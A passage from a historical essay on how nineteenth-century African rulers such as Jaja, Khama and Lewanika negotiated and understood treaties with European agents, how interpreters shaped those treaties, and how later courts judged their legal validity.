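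When Consul Hewett arrived in 1884 with his printed protection treaty, Jaja asked what "protection" meant. Hewett answered in writing that Jaja would go on governing, since "the Queen does not want to take your country or your markets". Jaja would still sign only a preliminary agreement containing the first two clauses. Hewett reported that going through every clause with him would take too long, which suggests he may not have explained them fully to chiefs who signed faster. By the time Jaja accepted the main treaty at the end of the year, Hewett had sent thirty-seven others to London.

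Jaja struck out Article VI before he signed. Urhobo Digital Library Museum's *Treaties with Itsekiri of Benin River* reproduces the article's standard wording, which let citizens of all countries "freely carry on trade in every part of the territories" of the signatories. But he left in Article V, which bound him to act on the consul's advice, including advice about commerce, so a consul who wanted the markets open could advise him to open them.

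British merchants at Opobo soon formed a cartel to stop paying commissions to African traders. Jaja persuaded one firm, Miller, Brother and Company of Glasgow, to leave the cartel in return for a large share of his trade. The others tried to buy directly from the inland markets, so he turned back their white agents and flogged their African ones. In March 1886 Hewett ruled that the merchants could go upriver, and fined Jaja for breaking the treaty of 1873. The Foreign Office noticed that this treaty entitled Jaja to keep the merchants out, but the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, let the ruling stand. Ignoring the deletion of Article VI, he told Jaja that the 1884 treaty had replaced the older one and that no chief could obstruct trade for his own benefit.

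Jaja reminded the next foreign secretary, Lord Salisbury, of Hewett's promise, and sent his sons and several chiefs to London. Salisbury studied the case, largely agreed with Jaja, and saw no cause for war "according to any sort of rules of international right". In September 1887 the Foreign Office promised the envoys an inquiry. Others, including some Africans, wanted Jaja's monopoly broken. In August 1887, according to Hansard, a Liverpool MP had asked whether the government would protect traders from Bonny, as well as English firms, if they went to the markets behind Opobo.

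Harry Johnston, the acting consul, did not wait for the inquiry. He had already used the threat of a gunboat to make Jaja sign, under protest, an agreement lifting his trade restrictions. In September Johnston telegraphed for permission to remove Jaja. Ten minutes before the message reached London, the Foreign Office had sent Johnston a telegram approving his earlier conduct, and he took this as the answer to his request. He invited Jaja to a meeting on 19 September and assured him that there would be no force. When Jaja came, Johnston told him that if he refused to go to Accra for trial, the refusal would be treated as an admission of guilt, and Jaja was on his way within the hour.

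Rear-Admiral Walter Hunt-Grubbe, who held the inquiry at Accra, did not address Jaja's argument that the treaty preserved his control of trade. He found it unproven that Jaja had closed Ohambele, the main disputed market, but concluded that Jaja had failed to carry out the treaty loyally, partly because he had sent envoys to England without the consul's approval. In March 1888, according to Hansard, the under-secretary for foreign affairs told the Commons that Jaja had broken Article 5. The government thus used a clause Jaja had left in the treaty to punish him for sending envoys to London to defend his deletion of another clause.

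The Foreign Office's lawyers realised that Johnston had acted without authority, so the department ratified the arrest in April 1888 to avoid a lawsuit. Britain held Jaja in St Vincent and then Barbados. Salisbury privately feared that Jaja's death in exile would expose a deportation that no one could defend "according to European notions of good faith". Jaja died in Tenerife in July 1891, on his way home. In 1884 Nana Olomu, the most powerful Itsekiri chief, had also withheld his agreement to free trade, and Britain later deported him too.

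### Khama, Sebele and Bathoen in London

Khama, who ruled the Ngwato in what is now Botswana, accepted British protection in 1885 as a defence against the Ndebele and the Boers, and continued to govern his own people. Ten years later the main danger was Rhodes's company. Parsons (1997), in *Khama and Jameson*, recounts how Khama sent his regiments against Lobengula in 1893 and took them home once Bulawayo had fallen. Rhodes then came to Khama's capital and called him a coward in front of his people. By early 1895 the British government had promised Rhodes that the company would soon take over the Bechuanaland Protectorate. He wanted it partly as a base for a secret attack on the Transvaal, which Jameson was to lead.

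Khama and 135 other Ngwato petitioned the new colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, but Shippard, an old friend of Rhodes, held up the petition for a month. Khama therefore set out for London with two neighbouring rulers, Sebele of the Kwena and Bathoen of the Ngwaketse. Jameson, Robinson and finally Rhodes tried to talk them out of it on the way. When they landed, a reporter asked Khama whether the spoken assurances of Rhodes and Robinson satisfied him. He replied that the words "would be worth nothing if they are not placed on record". Rudd's unwritten promises to Lobengula had already proved worthless.

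The three rulers asked Chamberlain to leave them under the Queen's government. They said the company would sell their land and fill the country with liquor shops, and that the Shona and Ndebele already under its rule disliked it. Chamberlain had planned a short courtesy call, according to the Botswana newspaper Mmegi's *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 24)*, but listened for about two hours. He then went on holiday for six weeks, apparently hoping they would come to terms with the company while he was away.

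They went on a speaking tour instead, through the English Midlands and North, southern Scotland and south Wales. They began in chapels, where a Christian king who fought the liquor trade was sure to be welcome, then attended civic receptions, including one in Birmingham, Chamberlain's constituency. Sebele, who drank at home, abstained throughout the visit. When newspapers friendly to Rhodes revived the charge that Khama had deserted in 1893, according to Mmegi, he replied that his own column had quickly beaten the Ndebele, and he questioned whether the company was fit to govern. W. T. Stead, a prominent journalist who had greatly admired Rhodes, publicly took Khama's side.

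Chamberlain announced his decision on 6 November.

| Issue | What the rulers wanted | What Chamberlain decided |
|---|---|---|
| Government | To stay under the Queen | Each would govern his own reserve under the Queen, with a resident British officer and a new tax |
| Land | No transfer to the company | Three reserves with fixed boundaries; the company could have most of the remaining protectorate |
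| Railway | To yield land only to the British government | They gave up a strip along the Transvaal border to the government |
| Liquor | No sale of spirits | The ban stayed |

Mmegi adds that they had to let company troops cross their countries. Khama did especially well because his reserve included districts where other people had disputed his authority. Rhodes cabled that he objected to "being beaten by three canting natives".

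At the end of December Jameson invaded the Transvaal and surrendered within days. The scandal led Britain to abandon the transfer of the rest of the protectorate. In *Three men on a mission*, a review of Parsons's book about the rulers' journey, Niven concludes that modern Botswana would not exist without that journey. This gives the rulers slightly too much credit, since they had saved only their reserves and Jameson's failure saved the rest. But if they had stayed at home, the company would probably have had the whole protectorate before the raid began.

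Another Tswana envoy, Besele, a son of the Rolong chief, came to London that September, achieved nothing, and sailed for home after a few weeks. Mmegi reports that officials turned him away because Chamberlain had already authorised the company to take over Rolong land in the protectorate. Jameson assembled his raiders on that land.

### Lewanika and the Queen's supposed envoy

Lewanika ruled the Lozi, whom Europeans called the Barotse, from the flood plain of the upper Zambezi. Rivals had driven him out for a time in 1884–85, and the Ndebele raided his territory. He thought British protection had made his friend Khama safe, and he wanted the same. Many of his councillors disagreed. Some feared for the kingdom's independence, and others expected foreign protectors to make the king harder to overthrow. François Coillard, a French Protestant missionary, at first refused to write the request,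 but on 8 January 1889 he wrote to Shippard on Lewanika's behalf, asking for protection on terms like Khama's, as Mmegi's *The Scramble For Chobe (II)* relates.

The British government did not want to pay for another protectorate, but Rhodes offered to bear the cost. His agent, Frank Lochner, reached the Lozi in March 1890 and let them believe that he represented the Queen. Jonathan Jackson, in *History Today*, describes Lochner's party for Victoria's birthday, with slaughtered cattle, sports and fireworks. Lewanika addressed him as "Messenger to the Great Queen". Part of the council still resisted. Caplan (1969), in *Barotseland's Scramble for Protection*, finds that Khama's envoy was decisive, because he threatened the councillors with harsh retribution if they refused. Khama thought he was helping a friend to obtain the Queen's protection. Five years later, he had to defend himself against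 Rhodes's company.

On 27 June 1890 Lewanika granted the company a monopoly on minerals throughout his country for £2,000 a year and a 4 per cent royalty. One sentence stated that the agreement should "be considered in the light of a treaty or alliance" with Queen Victoria's government. Lewanika wanted such an alliance, but Lochner was a company employee and could not make one for the Queen.

Coillard interpreted for the court and did more than anyone to secure the agreement. Lochner told the company that it owed "as much, if not more" to Coillard as to himself. Coillard also persuaded Lewanika to hold out for the £2,000, four times Lochner's first offer, so he was trying to look after the king's interests. But he wanted the railway and postal service that Lochner promised, and this may have made him slow to question Lochner's credentials. When Rhodes offered him a post as the company's resident,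 he declined but promised his help. Louis Jalla, a fellow missionary, later thought that Coillard "had been deceived" and wrote that he himself had "never believed this", so Coillard could have found reasons for doubt within his own mission.

George Middleton, a former lay missionary who had returned as a trader, told Lewanika in September 1890 that the king had sold his minerals without getting the Queen's protection. Middleton had his own commercial motives, but he was right. That October he wrote to Salisbury on the king's behalf to repudiate the concession, but the letter took a year to arrive. Lewanika had also given Lochner two huge elephant tusks for Queen Victoria. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Dr James Johnston's account of a journey across Africa in 1891-2* describes the king's rage when someone read him a report that the tusks now decorated the company's boardroom. Coillard protested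 too, regretting that he might have been "a dupe and an accomplice".

Lewanika did not get the concession cancelled, but he kept renegotiating it, and a new one followed in October 1900. Kwalombota (2021), in *Negotiations, Agreements and Assurances with a bearing on the constitutional position*, stresses a clause that left the king's constitutional authority over his people untouched. In 1907 the Lozi complained that the company had broken the terms and demanded, without success, a "Native Protectorate" entirely separate from it. Two years later Lewanika gave the company more rights over land east of the Kafue river, and in return it extended the area closed to prospectors as far as the Portuguese border. Kwalombota, who campaigns for Barotse self-rule, presents this history as one of preserved sovereignty, but the agreements show Lewanika giving up control further out to protect the centre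 of his kingdom.

### Why the results differed

Khama, Jaja and Lobengula all tried to bypass the officials nearest to them, but Khama arrived while Chamberlain could still change the outcome, and his audience included people whose support Chamberlain needed. Parsons argues that Chamberlain hoped a concession to Khama would win back the Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, who filled the chapels where Khama and his two fellow rulers spoke and whom Chamberlain had alienated. Jaja's envoys convinced Salisbury, whose opinion mattered more than any consul's, but few people in Britain knew of the case before Johnston removed Jaja. Lobengula's envoys met the Queen in 1889 but did not gain a following like Khama's.

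Lewanika finally reached London in 1902, as a guest at Edward VII's coronation. The king's appendicitis delayed the ceremony, and Lewanika used the extra weeks to confront the company's directors about whose men would collect a new hut tax. The directors supported him, but Robert Coryndon, the British resident in Barotseland, didn't learn of the conversation for months and reversed many of their assurances. Colin Harding, another official there, admitted that Lewanika had reason to believe that British promises made in London counted for little on the Zambezi.

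Competition between European buyers helped African rulers only while it lasted. Henry Ware had obtained an earlier mineral concession from the Lozi and sold it to a Kimberley syndicate. The British South Africa Company bought it from the syndicate, and Ware then urged Lewanika to trust the company. Rhodes had absorbed his competitors for Lobengula's favour in much the same way. Jaja's arrangement with Miller, Brother and Company lasted longer because the firm profited from his monopoly. It advised him, sent a representative with his envoys to the Foreign Office and complained about his trial. But it was one trading house against several, and it had no influence over the navy. Khama and his companions did better by turning to the British government instead of the British South Africa Company, and they gave the government the railway strip.

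They could give up the strip because it was a small part of what they had. Jaja could not make a similar compromise, because British merchants wanted to buy palm oil without paying him, and his wealth and power depended on those payments. Lewanika's country had much less to attract Europeans, since the Zambezi flooded its central plain every year and the company spent little there. Britain mainly wanted it as a barrier to Portugal, and so had reason to make its king look powerful. Harding carried a phonograph to distant villages and played a recording of Lewanika's voice to prove how far the king's authority extended.

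## How the signatories understood the terms, and who translated them

Khama, Jaja and Lewanika each knew what they wanted from Britain and could say so. In many other negotiations, the European text depended on a word such as "cede" or "protectorate" that had no close equivalent in the ruler's own law, so an interpreter had to improvise one. The extent of the misunderstanding varied between societies. Surun contrasts West African states such as Dahomey and Fouta-Djalon, whose rulers thought about territory much as European governments did, with smaller states that had long owed allegiance to more than one powerful neighbour. The smaller states could fit a French protectorate into their existing arrangements, but the king of Dahomey could not because he did not think he was free to give up any part of his country.

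### Land, and the power to admit strangers

In 1861 King Docemo of Lagos signed a treaty giving Queen Victoria his port and island "freely, fully, entirely and absolutely". Other chiefs revolted because they did not accept that he owned all the land in Lagos. Ibhawoh (2013), in *Cultural Negotiations and Colonial Treaty-Making in Upper Canada and British West Africa*, explains that Docemo was king over the chiefs but had no absolute rights over the land, which the chiefs held in trust. He could transfer his political authority, but he had "nothing to transfer" in the land. In 1921 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, ruled that the colonial government must compensate one of these trustees, Chief Amodu Tijani, for land it had taken.

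The king of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, had the highest right over all the land but could not give any of it away. In August 1885, while King Glegle was away at war, his son Kondo and a broker named Julião Felix de Souza signed a treaty that gave Portugal a protectorate over the kingdom's coast. Nobody objected when the Portuguese arrived in September, and Glegle even gave their governor some ground for a "palace". The quarrel began when the Portuguese tried to act as judges. Dahomey's representatives explained that they had taken "protectorate" to mean the right to put up a flag on the coast, as trading companies already did. In 1887 Glegle told a Portuguese envoy that his country's laws did not let him cede even "a spoonful of land". He also wrote to the king of Portugal that he wanted friends to come and trade. Portugal withdrew the protectorate that year.

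Glegle had been using his power as ruler to admit strangers, whom he could allow to build, trade and raise a flag as guests under his law. Ceding the coast would have ended his law there, and he denied that any king of Dahomey could cede it. Iloo of the Tio probably also meant only to admit a guest when he welcomed Brazza.

Some treaties gave Europeans ownership of land but left its inhabitants the right to use it. In 1839 the chiefs of three villages on the Casamance river, in what is now Senegal, granted France a strip of riverbank 200 metres deep "in full ownership and sovereignty". They kept the right to farm their fields on the strip and to use its palm trees. A French lawyer would have called this a sale with some rights held back, but a chief whose people went on working the same fields could just as easily have thought he was letting the French stay there as guests.

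The king of Sine, further north, saw the danger in such grants. In 1849 the French asked him for a plot at Joal of 100 square toises (about 380 square metres) "and more if necessary", which they could occupy whenever they liked. He added a clause barring them from building a fort on it without a new agreement. The naval lieutenant who negotiated the treaty accepted the clause, but the governor of Senegal struck it out. The French built their fort ten years later, after a military expedition.

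### Gifts and prices

The Casamance treaty of 1839 promised each village goods worth fifty iron bars a year, the bar being a unit of account. Thirty went to the chief, fifteen to the *alcaty*, an official who could usually read and write, and the rest to their two envoys. The French called such payments "customs". Foreign merchants on that coast had long paid customs for the right to land and do business, and by paying they acknowledged the local rulers' authority. Surun therefore reads the payment as recognizing the chiefs' sovereignty, although the treaty described it as compensation for what they had ceded.

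French officers noted each year's payment in the margins of these treaties until 1848. In 1841 they added gunpowder and two iron bars to the customs of one village, Sandignéry, to make up for palm wood wrongly taken from local people. Two years later they gave Sandignéry's payment to a trader whose goods the villagers had looted. By then the French were treating the customs as an account they could deduct from, which is hard to reconcile with paying respect to a sovereign.

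The meaning of a payment also depended on which party seemed to be honouring the other. The Niger company's subsidy to Sokoto could be taken for tribute, while Stanley's monthly payments of cloth on the lower Congo looked like wages.

### Protection

On the West African coast, African hosts had once protected their European guests. According to a 1785 French report on the trading post at Albreda, on the Gambia river, the French had been paying customs to a local "protector of the nation". The report called the title "ridiculous", because the king of France protected his own friends. A century later, the emir of Nupe still saw himself as the protector of the traders he dealt with. A ruler with this experience would not have assumed that accepting protection made him a subordinate.

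France could promise both protection and independence in the same treaty. In January 1891 the ruler of San, in what is now Mali, placed his country under a French protectorate in the first article, and France recognised the city's independence in the second. Lawyers could reconcile the two by distinguishing foreign relations from internal government. Surun argues that many rulers consented because they took such treaties literally. Under the texts, the ruling family would keep its throne and local custom would continue. These rulers had understood most of the treaty correctly, but they could not have learned from it how heavily the French would later rely on the protectorate article.

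Nana Olomu, the Itsekiri chief who signed Hewett's treaty in 1884, may have understood protection as an exclusive friendship. In 1892 and 1893 Britain made similar treaties with the Urhobo, inland producers whose trade with Europeans the Itsekiri had controlled. In *Introduction to British Colonial Treaties in the Western Niger Delta*, Ekeh thinks Nana may have seen this as a betrayal. Nana attacked Urhobo towns that dealt directly with European firms. British officials replied that the 1884 treaty obliged him to bring them his disputes with his neighbours.

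Other rulers asked for protection to escape annexation. Afrolegends' *German Colonial Treaties in Africa* transcribes a petition in which the king of Little Popo, on the Togo coast, and his chiefs beg the German emperor to save them from the British. The wording may owe something to German merchants, who had their own reasons to keep Britain out. King's Collections' *Togoland treaty* reports that Gustav Nachtigal, the German envoy who made the Togo treaty of July 1884, also said local rulers had asked for help against the British. If the petition expresses the king's own view, he saw protection as the opposite of annexation.

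### Blood brotherhood

In October 1890 Frederick Lugard was building a station among the Kikuyu, in what is now Kenya, while working for the Imperial British East Africa Company, which had given him blank treaty forms. Nation's *The fraud that was the East Africa Protectorate* quotes his opinion that the forms were "an utter fraud", since no man who understood one would sign it. Instead of using them, he became the blood brother of a chief named Waiyaki and several others.

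Lugard and each chief sat on mats and skins and cut their forearms. They rubbed their arms together, and each ate a piece of meat that the other's blood was supposed to have touched. The chief's headmen held his weapons over his head and swore that his lands, food and house were Lugard's by day or night. Then Lugard's Somali interpreter, Dualla Idris, held a rifle over Lugard's head and recited the terms. The chief would sell food to the station, charge it no toll and do it no harm. Lugard would leave the chief's people alone and help them if the Maasai raided nearby. Lugard wrote this down and the chiefs made their marks. The Foreign Office approved and registered the treaties.

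Cordell's *Blood Partnership in Theory and Practice* (1979) examines such pacts in northern Equatorial Africa, mainly in what is now the Central African Republic. Unrelated people or groups exchanged blood and conditional curses to guarantee co-operation, creating a bond like kinship. The pacts made travel and long-distance trade safer, particularly where no strong state could do so. The Kikuyu were a different people, but Lugard's terms were equally reciprocal. Under them, a chief who swore that his lands were his brother's was offering hospitality and friendship, and could expect the same in return.

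The company used the ceremony to obtain marks on paper. Lugard dealt more fairly than most agents and left out the cession of government required by the printed forms. But the chiefs had no reason to suppose that a promise between brothers would be used in London to support a company's claim to the region. Peters went much further in Nguru, where he turned brotherhood with Mafungu into overlordship within two days. Three years earlier, a European in that part of East Africa had watched a man from the coast make brotherhood with a local man, so people there probably knew the ceremony as something travelling strangers did.

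Unlike a treaty in a government file, a blood pact could also lapse because people forgot it. Cordell cites a report from Ankole, in present-day Uganda, that blood pacts were supposed to be permanent but that people forgot them after two or three generations, because they were personal bonds outside the family line.

Other outsiders had used blood pacts for political ends before Europeans did. Al-Sanusi, the Muslim ruler of the slave-raiding state of Dar al-Kuti, made them to extend his influence among his non-Muslim neighbours. At Lugard's ceremonies, Dualla, who held the meat, sometimes used his finger to keep the blood off it. The chief then believed in a bond that, by his own rules, the other side had not completed.

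### The brokers

Dualla was very probably the Somali attendant who had witnessed Stanley's treaty with Ngombi and Mafela six years earlier. He had also visited the Kikuyu with another expedition, and *Nation* attributes much of Lugard's success to Dualla's popularity there. Waiyaki liked Dualla and relied on him, but Dualla was paid by Lugard.

An interpreter paid by an expedition had good reason to report that a chief understood and agreed, since his employer wanted a signature. He might also fear the ruler, as W. N. Thomas, the Niger company's interpreter, did at Bakundi. A softened translation pleased both sides at the time, and only the interpreter knew that they had heard different versions.

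Missionaries usually drew their salaries from societies in Europe, but they also wanted something from the agreements. Helm wanted order and Coillard wanted a railway. Traders were often the buyers themselves. In 1884, for example, rulers on the Cameroon coast ceded their territory to German trading firms, and within days Nachtigal placed it under the German Empire's protection. Resident advisers such as Moffat could steer a ruler with advice that sounded neutral.

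Felix de Souza, who interpreted at the signing in 1885 while also representing Dahomey, had more complicated loyalties. He was descended from a Brazilian slave trader whom an earlier king of Dahomey had made a dignitary, and he had inherited the family title of *chacha*. King Glegle trusted him, but some Portuguese officials considered him one of their own functionaries. When the Portuguese tried to hold court on the coast, he resisted them in Glegle's name, citing a letter, supposedly from the king of Portugal, that promised local customs would not change. He later said that he had not known what sovereignty was when he signed. Glegle charged him with high treason, and de Souza appears to have embezzled money connected with the treaty.

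Glegle could punish his broker, but only after the Portuguese had a signed treaty. Few rulers could find a neutral second translator before signing, because most people who knew both languages earned their living from the same trade or mission. Rulers who could read Arabic or Amharic were better able to check the terms, but only if the European side provided an official text in that language. Even Menelik relied on Yosef Neguse to compare the two versions of his treaty.

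Europeans also depended on brokers, but studies of African interpreters and clerks mostly cover the decades after the main treaties, when colonial governments employed them permanently. M’bayo, in *Mediating a complex cultural matrix*, finds that Muslim interpreters in Senegal ranked low in the French administration but controlled much of what their own people learned from it. Mopoho, in *Perception et autoportrait de l’interprète indigène en Afrique coloniale française*, argues that interpreters hired as go-betweens became as powerful as administrators and chiefs, although French officers distrusted and even despised them. In the northern Gold Coast, British officers complained of an "impenetrable hedge" of interpreters, clerks, soldiers and chiefs. Cristofaro (2023), in *The Rise of the ‘Impenetrable Hedge’*, traces the hedge's growth to these intermediaries' control of interpretation and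 violence. If officers with years in a district could not check what their interpreters said, an agent who stayed three days had little chance of knowing what a chief had heard.

### Kinds of deception

Agents and their backers misled people in several ways, and a precaution that worked against one could be useless against another.

| Kind of deception | Example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
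| False translation | Jameson had "deciding" translated as "reporting" when Moffat read Lobengula the Queen's second letter. | An independent interpreter in the room |
| True translation with the consequences left out | Lobengula heard that Rudd's party could do whatever mining required, but not how many men that meant. | Someone who had seen an industrial mine |
| Spoken promise left out of the text | Rudd promised to bring no more than ten white men. | Refusing to sign without a clause on it |
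| Two differing texts | Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale obliged Menelik in Italian and gave him a choice in Amharic. | A reader of both languages |
| Hidden principal | Lippert had Lobengula confirm a land grant that he had already agreed to sell to Rhodes's side. | News of a contract made elsewhere |
| Altered copy shown to others | Cape newspapers printed the Rudd Concession without the rifles. | The original document |
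| Signatory without authority | Peters treated both Mangungu and Muinin Sagara as sovereign over Msovero. | Questions to the neighbours |

Lobengula had documents translated back to him, but this could not have revealed Lippert's buyer, because the text itself was accurate. An altered copy deceives people other than the ruler, such as investors or ministers. A chief who had no authority over the land might know exactly what he was doing, and the people who lost by it were not there. One treaty that Stanley brought out of western Uganda in 1889 grants him, according to *Nation*, the "Sovereign Right" over the country of Mazamboni and two others, but only he and his European officers signed it.

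Whether a difference in understanding was deceit depends largely on what the European side knew. Antonelli had heard Menelik refuse an obligation and still left it in the Italian text. The Portuguese in Dahomey seem instead to have confused themselves, since they called their treaty a protectorate and then tried to govern the coast as if they had annexed it. French officers made the opposite mistake. In the early 1860s Governor Jauréguiberry "annexed" Toro, on the Senegal river, in a treaty that left its ruler, laws and religion in place. He told his minister that he had used the word only so the new treaty would not look like a retreat from the last one. Thomas's translation at Bakundi falls between deceit and confusion, because he had misunderstood the word "ceding" but would not have dared to explain it correctly.

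Some rulers understood the terms and signed because they had little choice. In 1871 the French restored Lat Dior as king of Cayor, in Senegal, but took away five of his provinces. He wrote beneath the treaty that he accepted "the conditions that you have imposed upon me". The Itsekiri chiefs refused articles on free trade and missionaries in 1884. In August 1894 they accepted both aboard a British warship, in a treaty that also promised them immunity for past offences if they behaved. Nana stayed away because he feared deportation, and the British deported him within weeks.

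These cases weaken Lugard's argument that nobody who understood a one-sided treaty would sign it, because a defeated or frightened ruler might. The argument is more convincing for the East African chiefs he had in mind, whom the company had not defeated and could not protect.

### Rulers who understood, and later claims of ignorance

Ekeh doubts that the chiefs of any Nigerian community understood the protection treaties, which were printed in England and which British agents "interpreted" for them. The Itsekiri, who had traded with Europeans for four centuries, are a strong exception in Ekeh's own account. The two articles they held back in 1884 would have admitted competitors and missionaries. Three weeks after the signing, they obtained British backing for a claim against their neighbours when Hewett added a certificate recognising their authority over both banks of the Escravos river,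 one of the main ways into the western delta.

Lat Dior also bargained closely when he was not recovering from a defeat. In 1879 the French wanted to run a railway across Cayor between Dakar and Saint-Louis. He gave them the use of the land needed for track and stations, but barred garrisons and stopped his own subjects from escaping his authority by moving onto railway land. In a further agreement he secured wages and a rice ration for the labourers and banned the employment of children under twelve. Before sealing it, he had his judge add that nobody had to do more work than he could.

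Good advisers made a difference. Mwanga, the king of Buganda, could probably read very little, but missionaries had lived near his capital for more than a decade. His treaty with Lugard of December 1890 covers specific matters in four handwritten pages, while the company's usual form filled less than one. The missionaries were Catholic and Protestant rivals, so each side had a motive to point out what the other had missed.

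The Egba, a Yoruba people in what is now Nigeria, had their own literate advisers, the Saro. The Saro were freed slaves and their families who had come back from Sierra Leone as teachers, traders and clergy. In the 1860s one of them, George William Johnson, objected to British officials making agreements with individual chiefs and insisted that a single board speak for the Egba abroad. This would have prevented an agent from choosing the chief most willing to sign. A treaty of 1893 recognised Egba independence, and an Egba government ran the country until 1914.

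Since rulers knew that a treaty's value depended on other governments accepting it, they had a reason to claim later that they had been misled. Ibhawoh, following the political scientist Saadia Touval, gives Lobengula as an example of a ruler who used this claim as a pretext. Lobengula had a motive, but Helm's letter about the spoken promises shows that his claim was more than a pretext.

The case of Dahomey is harder to judge. The historian Joseph Adrien Djivo suggests that Glegle may have let his son and de Souza sign so that he could disown the treaty later. That would explain why he objected only when the Portuguese began to act as judges. But he would have behaved the same way if he thought he had only allowed a flag, which also fits what his representatives said. Glegle's prosecution of de Souza is weak evidence against a ruse, since the prosecution may have had more to do with de Souza's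 rivals and his handling of the money.

European governments also reinterpreted their own treaties when it suited them. Once France was no longer competing for Egba friendship, Governor William MacGregor of Lagos insisted that the treaty of 1893 had never been intended to make the Egba an independent state. Another British official later said that the word "independent" had been "a mere phrase".

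## Whether the treaties were valid in law

British officials could dismiss the word "independent" as a mere phrase because African signatories had almost nowhere to enforce a treaty. An agreement of 1904 promised the Maasai of what is now Kenya a reserve in Laikipia for as long as they existed as a people, but in 1911 the government obtained a second agreement that moved them out. A group of Maasai sued in a colonial court. In 1913 British judges in East Africa ruled that the Maasai were a foreign nation under British protection, and that the agreements were therefore treaties between sovereigns, which no ordinary court could enforce against the Crown. The Maasai could not go to an international tribunal either, because other governments did not accept them as a state.

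Nineteenth-century doctrine was contradictory in that European governments treated African rulers as sovereign enough to sign away territory, but often not enough to enforce what they had been promised.

### Jurists then and since

John Westlake, who taught international law at Cambridge, judged a people's legal standing by whether its government could protect Europeans who settled on its land. Most African societies failed this test. Westlake thought their rulers could grant rights that they understood and exercised themselves, but could not cede sovereignty in the European sense. On his view, Peters's treaties, which transferred powers defined in German constitutional law, were worthless as cessions. That did not help the chiefs who had signed, since Westlake left their treatment to the conscience of whichever power took the territory.

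The French jurists Henry Bonfils and Gaston Jèze held instead that a people with its own political organisation was sovereign, and that no state could simply occupy its land. This view gave Africans more rights, but it also gave more legal weight to the treaties their rulers signed, because a sovereign can cede his country by treaty.

Later legal historians have divided along similar lines. In *The European-African Confrontation* (1973), Charles Alexandrowicz argued that an older law of nations had recognised African rulers as full parties to treaties, and that Europeans then broke those treaties by turning protectorates into colonies. Mamadou Hébié's *Souveraineté territoriale par traité* (2015) also treats the agreements as real treaties, based on how states used them. Antony Anghie thinks European jurists allowed Africans just enough legal personality to transfer their rights. Inge Van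 Hulle's *Britain and International Law in West Africa* (2020) focuses less on professors than on the consuls, naval officers and traders who improvised rules on the coast. Alexandrowicz and Hébié best explain why foreign ministries argued over whose treaties were better, but Anghie's account is more useful for understanding what happened when African signatories tried to rely on theirs.

### Southern Rhodesia, 1918

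By 1914 the British South Africa Company and the white settlers of Southern Rhodesia were disputing who owned the land that the company had not yet granted. The Colonial Office (1914) told the government's lawyers that the company had always treated this land as private property. The settlers' representatives replied that the company held it only as the country's administrator. Francis Thompson, who had helped to obtain the Rudd Concession, offered to give evidence on whether Lobengula's grants were valid. The colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, asked the lawyers whether they could word the question to exclude that subject.

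The Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), delivered in July 1918, dealt with rival claims to the land by the company, the settlers' representatives, the Crown and the African inhabitants. Private donors in Britain paid for the African inhabitants' counsel. The judges found that the land belonged to the Crown. Lord Sumner reasoned that the war of 1893 was a conquest, and that when a British company conquers territory it does so for the Crown. The Crown had never formally annexed the country, but it had shown that it meant to own the land by setting up a system of white settlement and native reserves in 1894 and 1898. The company could go on selling land as the Crown's agent and recover what it had properly spent on government.

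The company had also relied on the Lippert concession. Sumner read it as a private contract that let Lippert allot land in Lobengula's name but did not give him ownership of it. He held that it could bind only Lobengula's successors to the throne, not a conqueror who came "by right of the sword". The company argued that Lobengula had granted every right over land that he knew of, so the law should treat the grant as full ownership. Sumner answered that this did not follow, just as a man who sells ten bullocks because he cannot count any higher has not sold a herd of hundreds.

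Sumner said that courts rightly scrutinised grants that white financiors obtained from "untutored aborigines", but he did not scrutinise Lippert's concession. Officials had certified that it exactly reflected Lobengula's understanding, and Sumner accepted this, though he remarked that it implied surprising acumen on the king's part. Moffat, who gave the certificate, had known that Lippert was secretly buying for Rhodes's side. In 1920, according to Hansard, Colonel Josiah Wedgwood asked why the judges had not seen Lippert's letter about what Lobengula thought he had granted. The minister replied that the concession itself was much more material than one man's account of another's view.

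The Africans' counsel argued that their clients had owned the land since time immemorial and had never agreed to part with it. Sumner placed the Ndebele and Shona towards the bottom of a scale of social organisation, where he thought it idle to look for anything like English property. He held that the exact nature of their rights did not matter. If the rights were not private property, they had passed to the Crown on conquest, and if they were, the Crown's later orders had extinguished them. He added that such rights would have been "fatally inconsistent with white settlement", which had by then succeeded. This last argument is weak because it uses the result of taking the land to show that the taking was lawful.

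The Rudd Concession fared much better. Sumner noted that the Crown had always recognised the company's mineral rights under it as valid private rights. The concession therefore remained in force after the war that destroyed Lobengula's kingdom. The Spectator (1918) praised the judgment as "a model of good law and good sense" but did not mention the African claim.

### Lagos, 1921

Three years later the Privy Council reached a very different result over land at Apapa, near Lagos. The colonial government had taken the land for public purposes, and the parties disputed how much it owed the community of Chief Amodu Tijani. The colony's chief justice had held that the chief lost only a lord's right to manage the land and collect a nominal rent. In *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921), Viscount Haldane ruled that the government must pay as if it were buying full ownership,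 and that the community must share the money.

Haldane warned against describing African land tenure in English terms, which judges tended to do without noticing. King Docemo's cession of 1861 had given Britain sovereignty, but a change of sovereign did not by itself disturb rights in the land, so general words of cession had to be read as leaving those rights in place. Haldane also found no evidence that Benin's earlier conquest of Lagos had ended the community's rights.

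Lawyers can reconcile the two rulings because Britain had announced in 1862 that it would respect property in Lagos, whereas its orders for Southern Rhodesia gave the land to others. But the judges were also deciding claims with very different consequences. Amodu Tijani's claim cost the government some compensation, while the Ndebele and Shona claim would have threatened the basis of white settlement across a whole colony.

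### The island of Palmas and intertemporal law

In 1928 the Swiss jurist Max Huber ruled at the Permanent Court of Arbitration that Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, belonged to the Netherlands and not the United States. The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898. The Netherlands relied on two centuries of authority there and on contracts with neighbouring princes going back to 1677.

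He held that contracts with native rulers whom the community of nations did not recognise were not treaties in international law, but were facts that the law sometimes had to take into account. He regarded such a contract as a way of organising a colony internally, "not an agreement between equals". A European state could therefore use one as evidence against a rival, but the ruler who had signed it could not invoke it as a treaty.

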